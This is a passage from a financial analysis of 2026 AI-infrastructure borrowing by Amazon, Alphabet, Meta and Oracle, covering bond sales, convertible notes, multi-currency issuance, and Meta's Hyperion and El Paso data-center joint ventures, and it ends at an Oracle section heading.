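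Such a small concession gives Amazon little reason to build less. D'Innocenzio reports that later in July Jassy raised the year's spending plan by $20 billion to $220 billion, an increase 400 times the yearly cost of the concession. Amazon may have settled on the increase before the bond sale, but the sale evidently did not deter it. The company also had enough money to pay interest. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September, 29 percent more than a year earlier.

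Investor demand is a more plausible limit. Final orders exceeded the amount on sale by $82 billion in March but by only $16 billion in July, so Amazon had much less room in July to sell more bonds or cut the spread further. A company in that position can pay more, wait, or look for buyers in other markets.

### Did Amazon stop borrowing after July?

According to The Next Web's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (2026), Amazon told its banks in July that it planned to issue no more debt in 2026. This mattered to investors because another sale could lower the price of the bonds they had just bought.

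Nine weeks later, on September 9, Amazon sold its first bonds in pounds, raising £4.25 billion ($5.76 billion) in four parts with maturities of 3 to 19 years. Yields ranged from about 5.2 to 6.7 percent. Final orders were 2.5 times the amount on sale, compared with five times for Alphabet's sale in pounds in February. Gordon Shannon, a fund manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, attributed the weaker demand to concern about the hyperscalers' continued borrowing (Bahceli, *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*).

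The Bloomberg report in Transport Topics gives a narrower version of Amazon's statement, in which the July sale met the company's US dollar needs for the year and any further dollar sale would be "opportunistic". The sale in pounds is consistent with this version. Amazon's next step is also technically consistent with it, although it stretches the meaning of "opportunistic".

On December 1 Amazon priced $13 billion of US dollar convertible notes, which are bonds that the holder can exchange for shares. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026), each $1,000 note converts into 2.9306 shares, at a price of $341.23 per share, 30 percent above that day's closing price of $262.48. At the closing price, the shares from one note would be worth $769, so nobody would convert. At $400 per share, they would be worth $1,172. If the share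 price never rises far enough, the holder gets the $1,000 back in January 2030.

Investors accept a low interest rate, 0.75 percent, in return for that chance. Amazon's borrowing cost is higher than that rate because it is spending $1.385 billion of the proceeds on capped calls, contracts that offset some of the new shares it would have to issue if holders convert. After that purchase and the banks' charges, it keeps about $11.6 billion and must repay $13 billion about three years later. Including interest, the loan costs about 4.6 percent a year, the same as the lowest fixed rate on the July bonds. The capped calls would pay Amazon if its shares rose past the conversion price, so the final cost depends on the share price.

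Amazon has not explained publicly why it borrowed again, beyond giving the usual "general corporate purposes" for the convertible. The two later sales raised $18.8 billion, close to the $20 billion it added to its spending plan after the July sale. If the extra spending was the reason, it would explain why a statement made in good faith on July 7 was out of date by September.

### The year's total and Amazon's rank

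By early December Amazon had sold about $111 billion of debt in 2026:

| Date | Kind of debt | Amount | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Dollar bonds | $37 billion | $37.0 billion |
| March 11 | Euro bonds | €14.5 billion | $16.8 billion |
| May | Swiss franc bonds | CHF 2.82 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| June 8 | Canadian dollar bonds | C$14 billion | $10.0 billion |
| July 7 | Dollar bonds | $25 billion | $25.0 billion |
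| September 9 | Sterling bonds | £4.25 billion | $5.8 billion |
| December 1 | Dollar convertible notes | $13 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Total | | | About $111 billion |

The total will be $113 billion if the banks use their option to buy another $2 billion of the convertible. Without the convertible, the total is about $98 billion, close to Brill's figure of about $99 billion for November 30. The sterling sale also explains most of the gap between Wood's total for the group and Brill's, because Wood's count came out just before the sale.

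Amazon was the largest borrower among the hyperscalers in 2026. In July, Bank of America put its borrowing at $92 billion, more than that of Alphabet, Meta or Oracle, and by Brill's count it was still about $19 billion ahead of Alphabet at the end of November. It was probably also the largest corporate borrower in the world outside banking. To overtake it, another company would have had to sell about twice as many bonds in a year as Verizon did in its record 2013 sale.

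Amazon also ranks lower by total bonds outstanding, because other companies have been borrowing steadily for decades. At the end of May, it was the eighth-largest borrower in a widely used index of Swiss franc corporate bonds, according to *AI Debt Sales Reshape Global Corporate Bond Markets*.

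## Alphabet: $29 billion in August 2026

Wood's $29 billion figure for August appears to combine Alphabet's $25 billion sale of US dollar bonds on August 6 and its A$5.5 billion ($3.9 billion) sale of Australian dollar bonds about two weeks later. Rijo reports that Alphabet's accounts show $28.7 billion raised from new notes between July and September, which is too little to include a third sale of any significant size.

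### The dollar sale

In late July, the month before its bond sale, Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast, which helped set off a selloff in technology companies' bonds, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up*. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that bond sales like Alphabet's needed higher concessions because investors' appetite was softening.

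The amounts and fixed rates below come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), a notice by Alphabet's lawyers. The floating rates come from The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026), which ranks the sale as the largest by any company worldwide that month.

| Due | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $750 million | Floating, 4.078% at first |
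| 2028 | $1.25 billion | 4.500% |
| 2029 | $500 million | Floating, 4.238% at first |
| 2029 | $2 billion | 4.625% |
| 2031 | $3.5 billion | 4.875% |
| 2033 | $2.5 billion | 5.200% |
| 2036 | $4.5 billion | 5.450% |
| 2046 | $3 billion | 6.250% |
| 2056 | $4.5 billion | 6.375% |
| 2066 | $2.5 billion | 6.500% |

Alphabet pays $1.33 billion a year in interest on the fixed-rate bonds, an average rate of 5.61 percent. In February it had sold $20 billion of dollar bonds at an average of 4.80 percent, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter. The average maturity was about the same in both sales, 15 years in February and 16 in August. At February's average rate, the fixed-rate bonds sold in August would have cost about $190 million a year less.

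Part of the increase came from higher Treasury yields. The banks opened the sale of the 40-year bond at a spread of 155 basis points and closed it at 130, according to Sina Finance's *谷歌母公司Alphabet发行250亿美元投资级债券，共十种* (2026). Subtracting the final spread from the 6.50 percent rate gives a Treasury yield of about 5.2 percent. The same calculation for Amazon's 40-year bonds gives 4.75 percent in March and 5.0 percent in July. Alphabet's spread was also about 5 basis points wider than Amazon's July spread, although Alphabet has the higher credit rating.

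Orders reached about $115 billion, 4.6 times the amount on sale, according to Yicai's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026). This was probably a peak and not a final figure, because Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, published it about three hours before Sina reported the final spread. The comparable peaks for Amazon's two big dollar sales in 2026 were lower, at 3.4 times in March and 2.5 times in July.

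The new bonds also offered investors spreads up to 40 basis points above those on Alphabet's existing bonds, according to Yicai. If that was the gap at the opening spread on the 40-year bond, the older bonds were trading at a spread of about 115 basis points, and the final concession, or extra spread over existing bonds, was about 15 basis points. Amazon's concession on its longest bonds in July was 18 to 21 basis points.

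The new bonds also showed how far the older ones had fallen in price. The longest bond sold in February, due in 2066, probably pays 5.75 percent, the highest rate in that sale. At a yield of 6.50 percent, it would be worth about $89 per $100 of face value. Much of the drop in price must have come before August, as Treasury yields rose.

Alphabet told investors through its banks that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. Yicai took this as an attempt to calm fears of a flood of technology debt. Alphabet seems to have kept to the plan in 2026, since Brill's count of $45 billion in dollar bonds at the end of November equals the total of its February and August sales.

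### The Australian sale

The plan left Alphabet free to borrow elsewhere, and by August 19 it had sold its first "Kangaroo" bonds, which are Australian dollar bonds from foreign borrowers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists six parts of the sale, with maturities of 3 to 20 years. Four have fixed rates, from 5.20 to 6.90 percent, and the other two, which total A$2.25 billion, have floating rates.

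Allens (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, put the orders at about A$18 billion, or 3.3 times the amount on sale. Both the sale and the order book were the largest ever for a corporate bond in Australia. No large US technology company had sold a Kangaroo bond in almost a decade. Chamath De Silva, of the Australian fund manager Betashares, told DZRH he expected Amazon to be next.

### Alphabet's fundraising in 2026

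Most of the figures below come from Alphabet's second-quarter filing, converted at June 30 exchange rates. The August averages cover only the fixed-rate bonds.

| Month | Amount | In US dollars | Average interest rate | Average maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $20 billion | $20.0 billion | 4.80% | 15 years |
| February | £5.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 5.31% | 31 years |
| February | CHF 3.1 billion | $3.8 billion | 1.06% | 10 years |
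| May | €9.0 billion | $10.2 billion | 3.90% | 13 years |
| May | C$8.5 billion | $6.0 billion | 4.35% | 15 years |
| May | ¥576.5 billion | $3.6 billion | 2.65% | 8 years |
| August | $25 billion | $25.0 billion | 5.61% | 16 years |
| August | A$5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 6.12% | 11 years |
| Total | | About $80 billion | | |

Alphabet completed the three February sales in less than 24 hours, as Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026) reported. The face value of its long-term debt rose from $49.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $101.1 billion at the end of June, and the August sales took it to about $130 billion.

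Alphabet also sold shares. On June 3, Alphabet (2026) announced it would raise $84.75 billion "to Expand AI Infrastructure and Compute", a more specific purpose than it gave for any of the year's bonds. By the end of June it had received $30.5 billion from common shares and $19.1 billion from mandatory convertible preferred shares, which pay a 6.25 percent dividend until they convert into common shares. It sold another $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, bringing the total to $62 billion.

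The preferred dividend is higher than the interest rate on nearly all of Alphabet's bonds. But the company doesn't have to repay preferred shareholders in cash, so the shares give lenders more protection against losses while its debt is growing fast. They also leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

### Why Alphabet borrows in seven currencies

Alphabet has one of the highest credit ratings of any company and could have sold all of its 2026 bonds in dollars. It would then have sold $80 billion of dollar bonds instead of $45 billion, in a market where investors were already asking for higher concessions. Many insurers and pension funds in Switzerland, Japan or Britain prefer bonds in their own currency because they make their payments in it, so a sale in francs or yen reaches investors who might not buy dollar bonds.

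Low interest rates abroad are a weaker reason to borrow in foreign currencies than they appear. Suppose one-year interest rates are 1 percent in yen and 4.5 percent in dollars, and a dollar buys 150 yen. A company that borrows ¥15 billion can exchange it for $100 million and will owe ¥15.15 billion in a year. If the yen rises against the dollar before then, the debt will cost more dollars to repay.

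The company can remove that risk by agreeing with a bank today on the exchange rate at which it will buy back the yen. The bank will offer about 145 yen to the dollar instead of 150, because the agreed rate has to offset the gap in interest rates. At 145, ¥15.15 billion costs $104.5 million, so the company still pays 4.5 percent. For longer loans, companies use a cross-currency swap, which applies the same principle to each interest payment and to the final repayment.

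After hedging, a foreign bond is cheaper only if foreign investors accept a smaller spread than US investors do. GlobalCapital's *Alphabet floods Kangaroo market with record A$5.5bn debut* describes the Australian bonds as priced at a modest concession to Alphabet's dollar bonds, which means the company paid slightly more than it would have in the US. It evidently thought the new buyers were worth the extra cost.

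Alphabet can also leave some foreign debt in its original currency. Half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from outside the US, and it owns subsidiaries whose assets are in euros, pounds and other currencies. When the euro rises, Alphabet's euro debt costs more in dollars, but its European subsidiaries are worth more too. At the end of June, Alphabet was using about half of its foreign-currency debt, $23.8 billion, as this kind of hedge.

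On debt like that, the company keeps the lower interest rate but must make payments in a currency that may rise. The Swiss bonds pay an average of 1.06 percent, against 4.80 percent on the dollar bonds Alphabet sold the same week. Ignoring the difference in maturity, the franc would have to gain about 3.7 percent a year against the dollar to cancel out the saving.

Alphabet's sterling and Swiss franc sales in February were the largest corporate bond sales ever in those currencies. Its Canadian sale also set a record, which Amazon broke in June. In Japan, Alphabet's sale was about a third larger than the previous record for a foreign company, set by Berkshire Hathaway's ¥430 billion sale in 2019 (Invezz, 2026).

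Alphabet has quickly become a major borrower in Europe. It had no euro bonds before 2025, and by June 2026 it had about €22 billion outstanding. It also owed slightly more in Swiss francs than Amazon, which was the eighth-largest borrower in the Swiss corporate bond index in late May. If the index counts all of Alphabet's bonds, the company went from having no Swiss franc debt to being one of the index's eight largest borrowers in under four months.

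A fund that limits its lending to any one company can reach that limit sooner in a small market, where a single sale makes up more of the bonds available. The sterling market may already be harder to borrow in, judging by the weaker orders for Amazon's September sale.

### The 100-year bond

The sterling sale in February included £1 billion ($1.3 billion) of bonds that mature in 2126 and pay 6.125 percent a year. Particle News reported orders for nearly ten times that amount and listed pension funds and insurers among the buyers. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since 1997.

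The bond's long maturity has a limited effect on its price, because money due in the distant future is worth little today. At a yield of 6.125 percent, the £100 that Alphabet will repay in 2126 is worth 26 pence now. All payments after the fortieth year, including interest, make up only about 9 percent of the price, so a buyer is paying mostly for the first four decades of fixed income.

The bond is also only about 1 percent of Alphabet's debt. The same questions apply on a larger scale to the company's 20- to 40-year bonds, which made up $10 billion of the August dollar sale alone.

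### Long bonds and short-lived chips

In 2023 Alphabet began writing off its servers over six years instead of four. It takes up to 25 years to write off buildings. Its 2026 accounts are consistent with a six-year life for servers. Alphabet reports that servers and network equipment make up about 60 percent of its technical infrastructure, or roughly $135 billion on average over the first half of the year. Writing that off over six years would produce about $11 billion of depreciation every half-year, and Alphabet's depreciation on all its property in the first half was $13.6 billion.

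A server bought in August 2026 will have no value on Alphabet's books by 2032, when $17 billion of the $25 billion in dollar bonds the company sold that month will still be outstanding. Even a new building will have no book value left before the 30-year bonds mature.

Critics of long bonds worry that a company can easily cover its interest while losing money on what it bought. Suppose Alphabet buys $100 of servers with money from the 30-year bond at 6.375 percent. The interest is $6.38 a year. The servers must bring in about $20.60 a year after running costs to cover that interest and recover the $100 within six years. If they bring in only $10, Alphabet can still easily pay the interest, and nothing seems wrong for six years. By then the servers are worn out or obsolete, most of the $100 is gone, and the debt has 24 years left to run. A six-year loan with regular repayments of principal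 would have exposed the problem in the first year.

(The US Treasury objects to long corporate bonds for a different reason, their effect on its own borrowing.)

Lenders can reply that Alphabet's notes are senior unsecured debt, which gives holders a claim on the whole company, including the advertising business, rather than on particular equipment such as servers. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income was $40.8 billion, about 25 times its interest costs. Long bonds also protect the company from having to refinance in a bad year. If Alphabet had borrowed the whole amount through five-year notes, it would have to refinance all of it in 2031 at whatever rate lenders wanted.

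Alphabet also owns long-lasting property. By the end of June, it had spent about $99 billion on data center land, buildings and related assets already in use, and another $51 billion on office space. Before depreciation, these total more than all its debt, even after the August bond sale. Land does not wear out, and a building can stay in use after it is fully depreciated. Some of Alphabet's energy contracts also run until 2054.

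Servers account for about 60 percent of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. That leaves about $80 billion for everything else, roughly what the company raised from bonds. By the end of September, its operations had brought in enough money to pay for a full year of servers, so Alphabet does not have to buy chips with 40-year debt.

The bondholders' claim on the whole company has weaknesses, though. According to Particle News, analysts who study bond contracts found few meaningful restrictions in the February bonds, so lenders have little power to stop Alphabet from borrowing more. Alphabet will also have to pay other creditors from the same cash. At the end of June, it had $707.0 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing hardware and other components through 2030. It had also signed $85.2 billion of leases that had not yet started and guaranteed up to $43.8 billion of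 other companies' data center obligations. Its $101.1 billion of debt does not include any of these commitments.

Even so, Alphabet's shareholders would bear the first losses if the servers earned less than expected. In the example, the servers earn $10 a year but need to earn $20.60. Profits from Search and YouTube could cover the difference, and lenders would still receive their interest. A data center developer with no other business would have no other profits to cover the shortfall.

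## Meta: bonds yielding 7 percent and data center debt held by a separate company

Meta borrows for AI by selling bonds in its own name, as Amazon and Alphabet do, and by agreeing to rent data centers from ventures that its partners finance with their own debt. Wood's $223 billion figure includes Meta's own bonds but not its partners' debt.

### Meta's own bonds

Meta's $30 billion bond sale on October 30, 2025 had six parts, with maturities of 5 to 40 years. Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) gives interest rates from 4.20 percent on the 5-year bonds to 5.75 percent on the 40-year ones. Interest on all six parts adds up to $1.54 billion a year. Just over half of the money was borrowed for 20 years or longer.

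In April 2026 Meta sold another $25 billion of bonds, its only sale in the period Wood's figure covers. Its next sale, on November 3, raised $15 billion in five parts. According to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026), the bonds due in 2031 pay 5.85 percent and those due in 2033 pay 6.25 percent. A year earlier, Meta had paid 4.20 and 4.60 percent on bonds of the same lengths.

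The next day Meta sold its first euro bonds. Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026) puts the interest at about €479 million a year, an average of 5.3 percent. Investors offered €53 billion, more than for any earlier corporate bond sale in Europe, according to 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026). The order figures below for April and November 3 come from 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026).

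| Sale | Amount | Longest bond due | Orders | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | $30 billion | 2065 | $116 billion (final) | 3.9 |
| April 2026 | $25 billion | 2066 | $96 billion (peak) | 3.8 |
| November 3, 2026 | $15 billion | 2056 | $58 billion (peak) | 3.9 |
| November 4, 2026 | €9 billion ($10.1 billion) | 2065 | €53 billion | 5.9 |

Orders for Meta's dollar bonds barely changed as a multiple of the amount sold, but Meta had to pay more to attract them. In November, it first offered the 30-year bond at a spread of 250 basis points over Treasuries and sold it at 220, almost 90 more than in April. Meta also sold a smaller amount than in April and offered no 40-year bond.

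(Brill's breakdown of the year's sales, dated November 30, gives Meta $25 billion and no foreign bonds, so it must leave out both November sales. Adding them raises the hyperscalers' total from about $229 billion to about $254 billion, before Amazon's convertible notes.)

### The 40-year bond that yielded over 7 percent

In August 2026, Rebecca Patterson and Sebastian Mallaby discussed Meta's bond due in 2066 on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. According to Patterson and Mallaby, in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, it yielded "well over 7%", which was 140 to 180 basis points more than the 30-year Treasury. The Treasury yield had recently peaked at 5.31 percent. Only the top of the range gives a yield above 7 percent:

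5.31 percent (Treasury yield) + 1.80 percent (spread) = 7.11 percent

About three-quarters of the bond's yield was the return on US government debt, which Meta does not control. At a spread of 140 basis points over that debt, the bond would have yielded 6.7 percent.

The 7 percent in August was the return for an investor who bought an existing Meta bond secondhand at a lower price, not the interest rate Meta was paying. The bond must have come from the April sale, and its interest rate has not changed since. That rate was probably between 6 and 6.5 percent, judging by Treasury yields in the spring and Meta's spread at the time. The Straits Times carried an AFP report in early October that Meta "has had to offer" more than 7 percent, but that seems to have become true of its new bonds only in November. DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026), a machine-written brief, gives 7.5 percent as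 the highest yield in the November sale, which fits a 30-year Treasury yield of about 5.3 percent plus the spread of 2.2 percentage points.

| Bond | Date | Treasury yield | Spread | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 40-year | July, new | 5.0% | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| Alphabet, 40-year | August, new | 5.2% | 1.30% | 6.50% |
| Meta, due 2066 | August, secondhand | 5.3% | Up to 1.80% | Up to 7.1% |
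| Meta, 30-year | November, new | 5.3% | 2.20% | 7.5% |

The rise in yields reduced the value of bonds that investors already held. Meta's 40-year bond from October 2025 pays 5.75 percent. If it also yielded 7.1 percent in August 2026, it was worth about $82 per $100 of face value.

### Why Meta pays more than Amazon or Alphabet

Credit ratings explain little of the difference. S&P rates Meta AA-, one step below Amazon's AA and two below Alphabet's AA+, though another agency, Fitch, rates Amazon AA-. Moody's rated the November bonds Aa3, its equivalent of AA-, and expects Meta to keep more cash than debt.

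A more likely reason is that Meta has no large cloud business. Advertising brought in $55.0 billion of its $56.3 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). If Amazon or Alphabet builds more computing capacity than its own products need, it can rent out the rest through its established cloud business. Meta has to use its AI to sell more advertising or find a new source of income. It is also a large customer of other companies' clouds, and these contracts are a big part of the $237.7 billion in purchases it had committed to by the end of March.

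Long maturities also make Meta's borrowing look more expensive than it is on average. Mallaby mentions a shorter Meta bond that paid only 0.41 percentage points more than Treasuries. Its duration, roughly the average wait for a bond's payments, was 4.1 years. Investors evidently saw little risk that Meta would fail to pay in the next few years. Lending to Meta until 2066 is riskier because it means relying on the advertising business of a company founded in 2004 for another four decades.

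Investors also expected Meta to sell more bonds. By August it had $55 billion more in bonds outstanding than a year earlier, and their average spread had widened by 44.6 basis points, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026). Its free cash flow fell from about $12 billion in the first quarter to -$2.12 billion in the third, a figure from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). In late October Meta expanded a plan to sell shares that could raise $97.5 billion. New shares would make its lenders safer, but lenders can also infer from the plan's size how much money Meta expects to need.

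The price may also reflect a legal risk. Meta disclosed in its filing that New Mexico's attorney general intended to seek up to $62.85 billion in penalties in a case about the company's platforms.

The euro sale shows the same gap between Meta and its rivals, though less clearly. Meta's average rate of 5.3 percent was about 1.4 times the 3.9 percent that Alphabet paid in May, which matches the headline of Ehsan (2026), *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*. If Ehsan is comparing those rates, some of the difference may have nothing to do with Meta's credit, because the sales were six months apart and the bonds had different maturities.

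### Hyperion, step by step

Hyperion is a data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, with an originally planned capacity of about 2 gigawatts. In October 2025, Meta moved the unfinished site into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. Meta (2025) put the cost of the buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment at about $27 billion. Meta didn't list servers, so this debt largely avoids the problem of paying for short-lived chips with long-term bonds.

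Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. Blue Owl put in about $7 billion in cash at the start. Meta contributed the land and the work already done, and took out about $3 billion in cash. Meta seems to have done this to reduce its stake to 20 percent, because at the end of 2025 it valued that stake at $1.83 billion, about a fifth of what the two sides had put in by then.

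Beignet Investor LLC sold the bonds. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) gives the amount as $27.3 billion and describes it as financing for Beignet's partnership with Meta. Blue Owl's funds therefore probably hold their 80 percent through Beignet, though some accounts treat Beignet as the joint venture itself. The buyers included PIMCO and BlackRock, which took more than $3 billion.

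The bonds raised more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the construction cost. Most of the difference probably covers interest until Meta's rent starts in 2029. At the 6.58 percent yield that Fortune (2025) reported, Beignet owes $1.8 billion a year in interest, or about $6.5 billion over that period.

Meta will rent the whole campus. Its first leases run for four years and commit it to about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. It can then renew until it has been there for 20 years. Beignet's 80 percent share of the rent would be about $2.5 billion a year, almost exactly what it would take to pay off $27.3 billion at 6.58 percent over 20 years. (This assumes level rent and ignores running costs.)

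Four years is a short commitment, since leases for data centers of this size usually last at least ten, according to the property news site Bisnow. On the same assumptions, Beignet would still owe about $24 billion if Meta left in 2033, and it might struggle to find another tenant for such a large campus.

### What happens if Meta leaves

Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation and applies only if Meta ends or does not renew a lease and certain other conditions are met.

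Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed amount has fallen to $25 billion. If the campus is worth $27 billion, Meta pays nothing. If it is worth $15 billion, Meta pays $10 billion, and if it is worth $5 billion, Meta pays $20 billion. In each case, the value of the campus plus Meta's payment is at least $25 billion, enough to cover the bonds.

Meta also took on much of the construction risk, according to a blog post based on S&P's analysis (findvalue23, in *Study*). The main risks fall as follows:

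| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Construction costs more than 105 percent of the budget | Meta pays the excess |
| Construction finishes late | Meta pays rent anyway, and gradually gets it back as credits |
| Meta leaves in the first 16 years and the campus has lost value | Meta, up to the guaranteed amount |
| Meta leaves after 16 years and the campus has lost value | The venture's owners, then the bondholders |
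| Meta cannot pay its rent or the guarantee | The venture's owners, then the bondholders |

The bondholders' risk after year 16 is fairly small, because Beignet would owe only about $8.5 billion by then on the repayment schedule above. The bondholders also depend on the valuation of the campus. If an appraiser set its value at $15 billion but the best buyer offered $10 billion, Meta's payment might not be enough. The bondholders' main risk is that Meta fails, which is also the risk of owning Meta's own bonds.

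### What the arrangement costs Meta

S&P, the only agency that rated the Hyperion bonds, gave them an A+, one step below Meta's own rating. Yet they yielded 6.58 percent, which Fortune described as close to the yield on junk bonds. Later that month, Meta sold its own 20-year bonds at 5.50 percent and 30-year bonds at 5.625 percent.

The difference is about one percentage point, or between $260 million and $295 million a year on $27.3 billion. The dollar amount would shrink as Beignet repaid the debt. Meta doesn't pay this interest directly, but its rent has to cover it. A credit rating one step lower would not normally add this much interest, so buyers probably also wanted compensation for the complicated structure and for bonds that are harder to resell because the sale was private.

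By November 2026, Meta's own 30-year bonds yielded more than the Hyperion bonds had at issue. Borrowing directly would still have been cheaper than borrowing through the separate company, because Meta could have sold more of its own bonds in October 2025, when they yielded less than the Hyperion bonds.

### Does it hide debt?

Meta's balance sheet includes its stake in the venture, worth $2.37 billion at the end of March, but none of the $27.3 billion of debt. Under US accounting rules, a company must include another company's debts in its own accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect that company's results and also bears significant gains or losses from it. Meta argues that the most important decisions for Hyperion are about finding new tenants or selling the buildings, and that it does not control them.

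That judgment is debatable, since Meta manages the construction, will run the property and is the only tenant. Meta's auditor, EY, listed the accounting treatment as a "key audit matter", according to the news item *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Auditors use that label for especially difficult judgments, and it does not mean they disagree with the company.

Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. The rent will appear on its balance sheet when the leases begin, but under accounting rules, renewal periods count only if the tenant is reasonably certain to use them. Rent for the first four years is $12.3 billion, while twenty years at the starting rate would be about $62 billion. The blogger findvalue23 claims that Meta split the lease into short periods to stop rating agencies from treating it as debt.

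Critics have a good case that Meta carries most of the risk that a borrower would. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, who were evidently relying on Meta more than on the building. The Information describes the deal as a model for technology companies that want to spend heavily on AI without hurting their credit ratings.

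Meta discloses the risk in a note to its quarterly filing, so investors who look only at its reported debt will miss it. The note lists a maximum possible loss of $45.99 billion on the venture, more than the whole campus will cost to build. That figure is the sum of Meta's stake, the money it still has to put in, the first four years of rent and the full guarantee.

Meta says the arrangement gives it flexibility. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts in July 2026 that such partnerships let the company reconsider its computing needs every four years. If Meta left while other companies still wanted data centers, the campus would keep its value and the guarantee would cost Meta little. But Meta would probably have to pay most of the guarantee if it left because demand for AI computing had collapsed. The arrangement therefore protects Meta much less from a general AI slump than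 four-year leases alone would.

The rating agencies say they already take Meta's role into account. According to The Information, S&P's analysts considered the Hyperion project fairly risky on its own and rated it A+ because of Meta's backing. David Tsui, who leads S&P's technology ratings, said the agency does not know whether unrated private financings, which its analysts never see, are equally well protected.

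### El Paso and Hyperion's expansion

Meta used the same structure again in July 2026 for a 1-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) announced that funds managed by BlackRock would own 80 percent of the venture and that the campus would start operating in 2028.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Partner with 80 percent | Blue Owl | BlackRock |
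| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Guaranteed amount at the start | $28 billion | $13 billion |
| First lease | 4 years | 4 years |
| Longest possible stay | 20 years | 20 years |
| S&P rating | A+ | A+ (preliminary) |

Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, puts the El Paso debt at $12.6 billion. The borrower is Sopaipilla Investor. S&P considered its credit quality close to Meta's because of the "substantial level of risk transfer to Meta", but rated it one step below Meta because the lenders have no direct claim on the campus. Fitch expected to rate the bonds AA-.

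In July Meta also announced that it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $50 billion. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta alone will own the new part. Li told analysts that in the long run Meta's own data centers are more efficient and give it more control.

### How much the $223 billion leaves out

Of the two deals, only El Paso falls within the eight months that Wood's figure covers. Adding its $12.5 billion would raise the total by about 6 percent, from $223 billion to $235.5 billion. Meta's share would rise by 50 percent, from $25 billion to $37.5 billion.

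Including Hyperion would raise the 2025 total from $108 billion to about $135 billion. With both deals included, borrowing in the first eight months of 2026 was 1.7 times the 2025 total, instead of 2.1 times. Leaving out the separate companies that hold this debt therefore makes borrowing look slightly lower than it was and its growth look faster.

At the end of June, Meta had $90.3 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt (Meta, 2026), so it could have repaid all its debt and had $6.6 billion left. If the two ventures' $39.8 billion of debt were counted as Meta's, the company would have been about $33 billion short, ignoring any cash the ventures had not yet spent.

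The $12.5 billion is a minimum for the borrowing that Wood's figure omits, because it covers only one announced deal by one hyperscaler. Data center developers also borrow against ordinary leases, and at the end of March Meta alone had signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet started. The Wall Street Journal estimated in August that nine large technology companies had about $3 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets, a figure Mallaby cites. Neither amount can be added to the $223 billion, because rent due over the next 20 or 30 years is not money borrowed in 2026 and pays for much more than a developer's debt.

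## Oracle and Microsoft: the weakest and strongest credit ratings in the group

S&P gives Microsoft its top rating, AAA. It gives Oracle BBB-, nine steps lower and one step above junk. Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026, while Microsoft had sold none by the end of November, by Brill's count. Microsoft's existing businesses bring in enough cash to pay for most of its data centers. Oracle, which grew by selling databases and other business software, needs money from lenders, new shareholders and customers who pay in advance.

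### Oracle's fundraising in 2026

In February Oracle announced a plan to raise up to $50 billion from debt and shares, and within days it had raised $30 billion, including $25 billion from bonds. Investors ordered $129 billion of the bonds, according to Richter, or 5.2 times the amount on sale, compared with a peak of 3.4 times for Amazon in March. The other $5 billion seems to have come from preferred shares, because Oracle now pays $81 million a quarter in preferred dividends, which would be about 6.5 percent a year on $5 billion.

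Oracle also told investors that it did not expect to sell more bonds in calendar 2026. Amazon made a similar statement in July and then borrowed again, but Oracle appears to have kept its word. Its accounts for June to August (Oracle, 2026) show $4.2 billion of debt repayments and no new bonds. It sold $20 billion of common shares instead, although its share price had roughly halved in a year.

Oracle will probably borrow more in early 2027. In June it said it would raise about $40 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027, including the $20 billion of shares. If the rest is debt, Oracle would have to sell it between January and May to keep its promise.

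### How much Oracle owes

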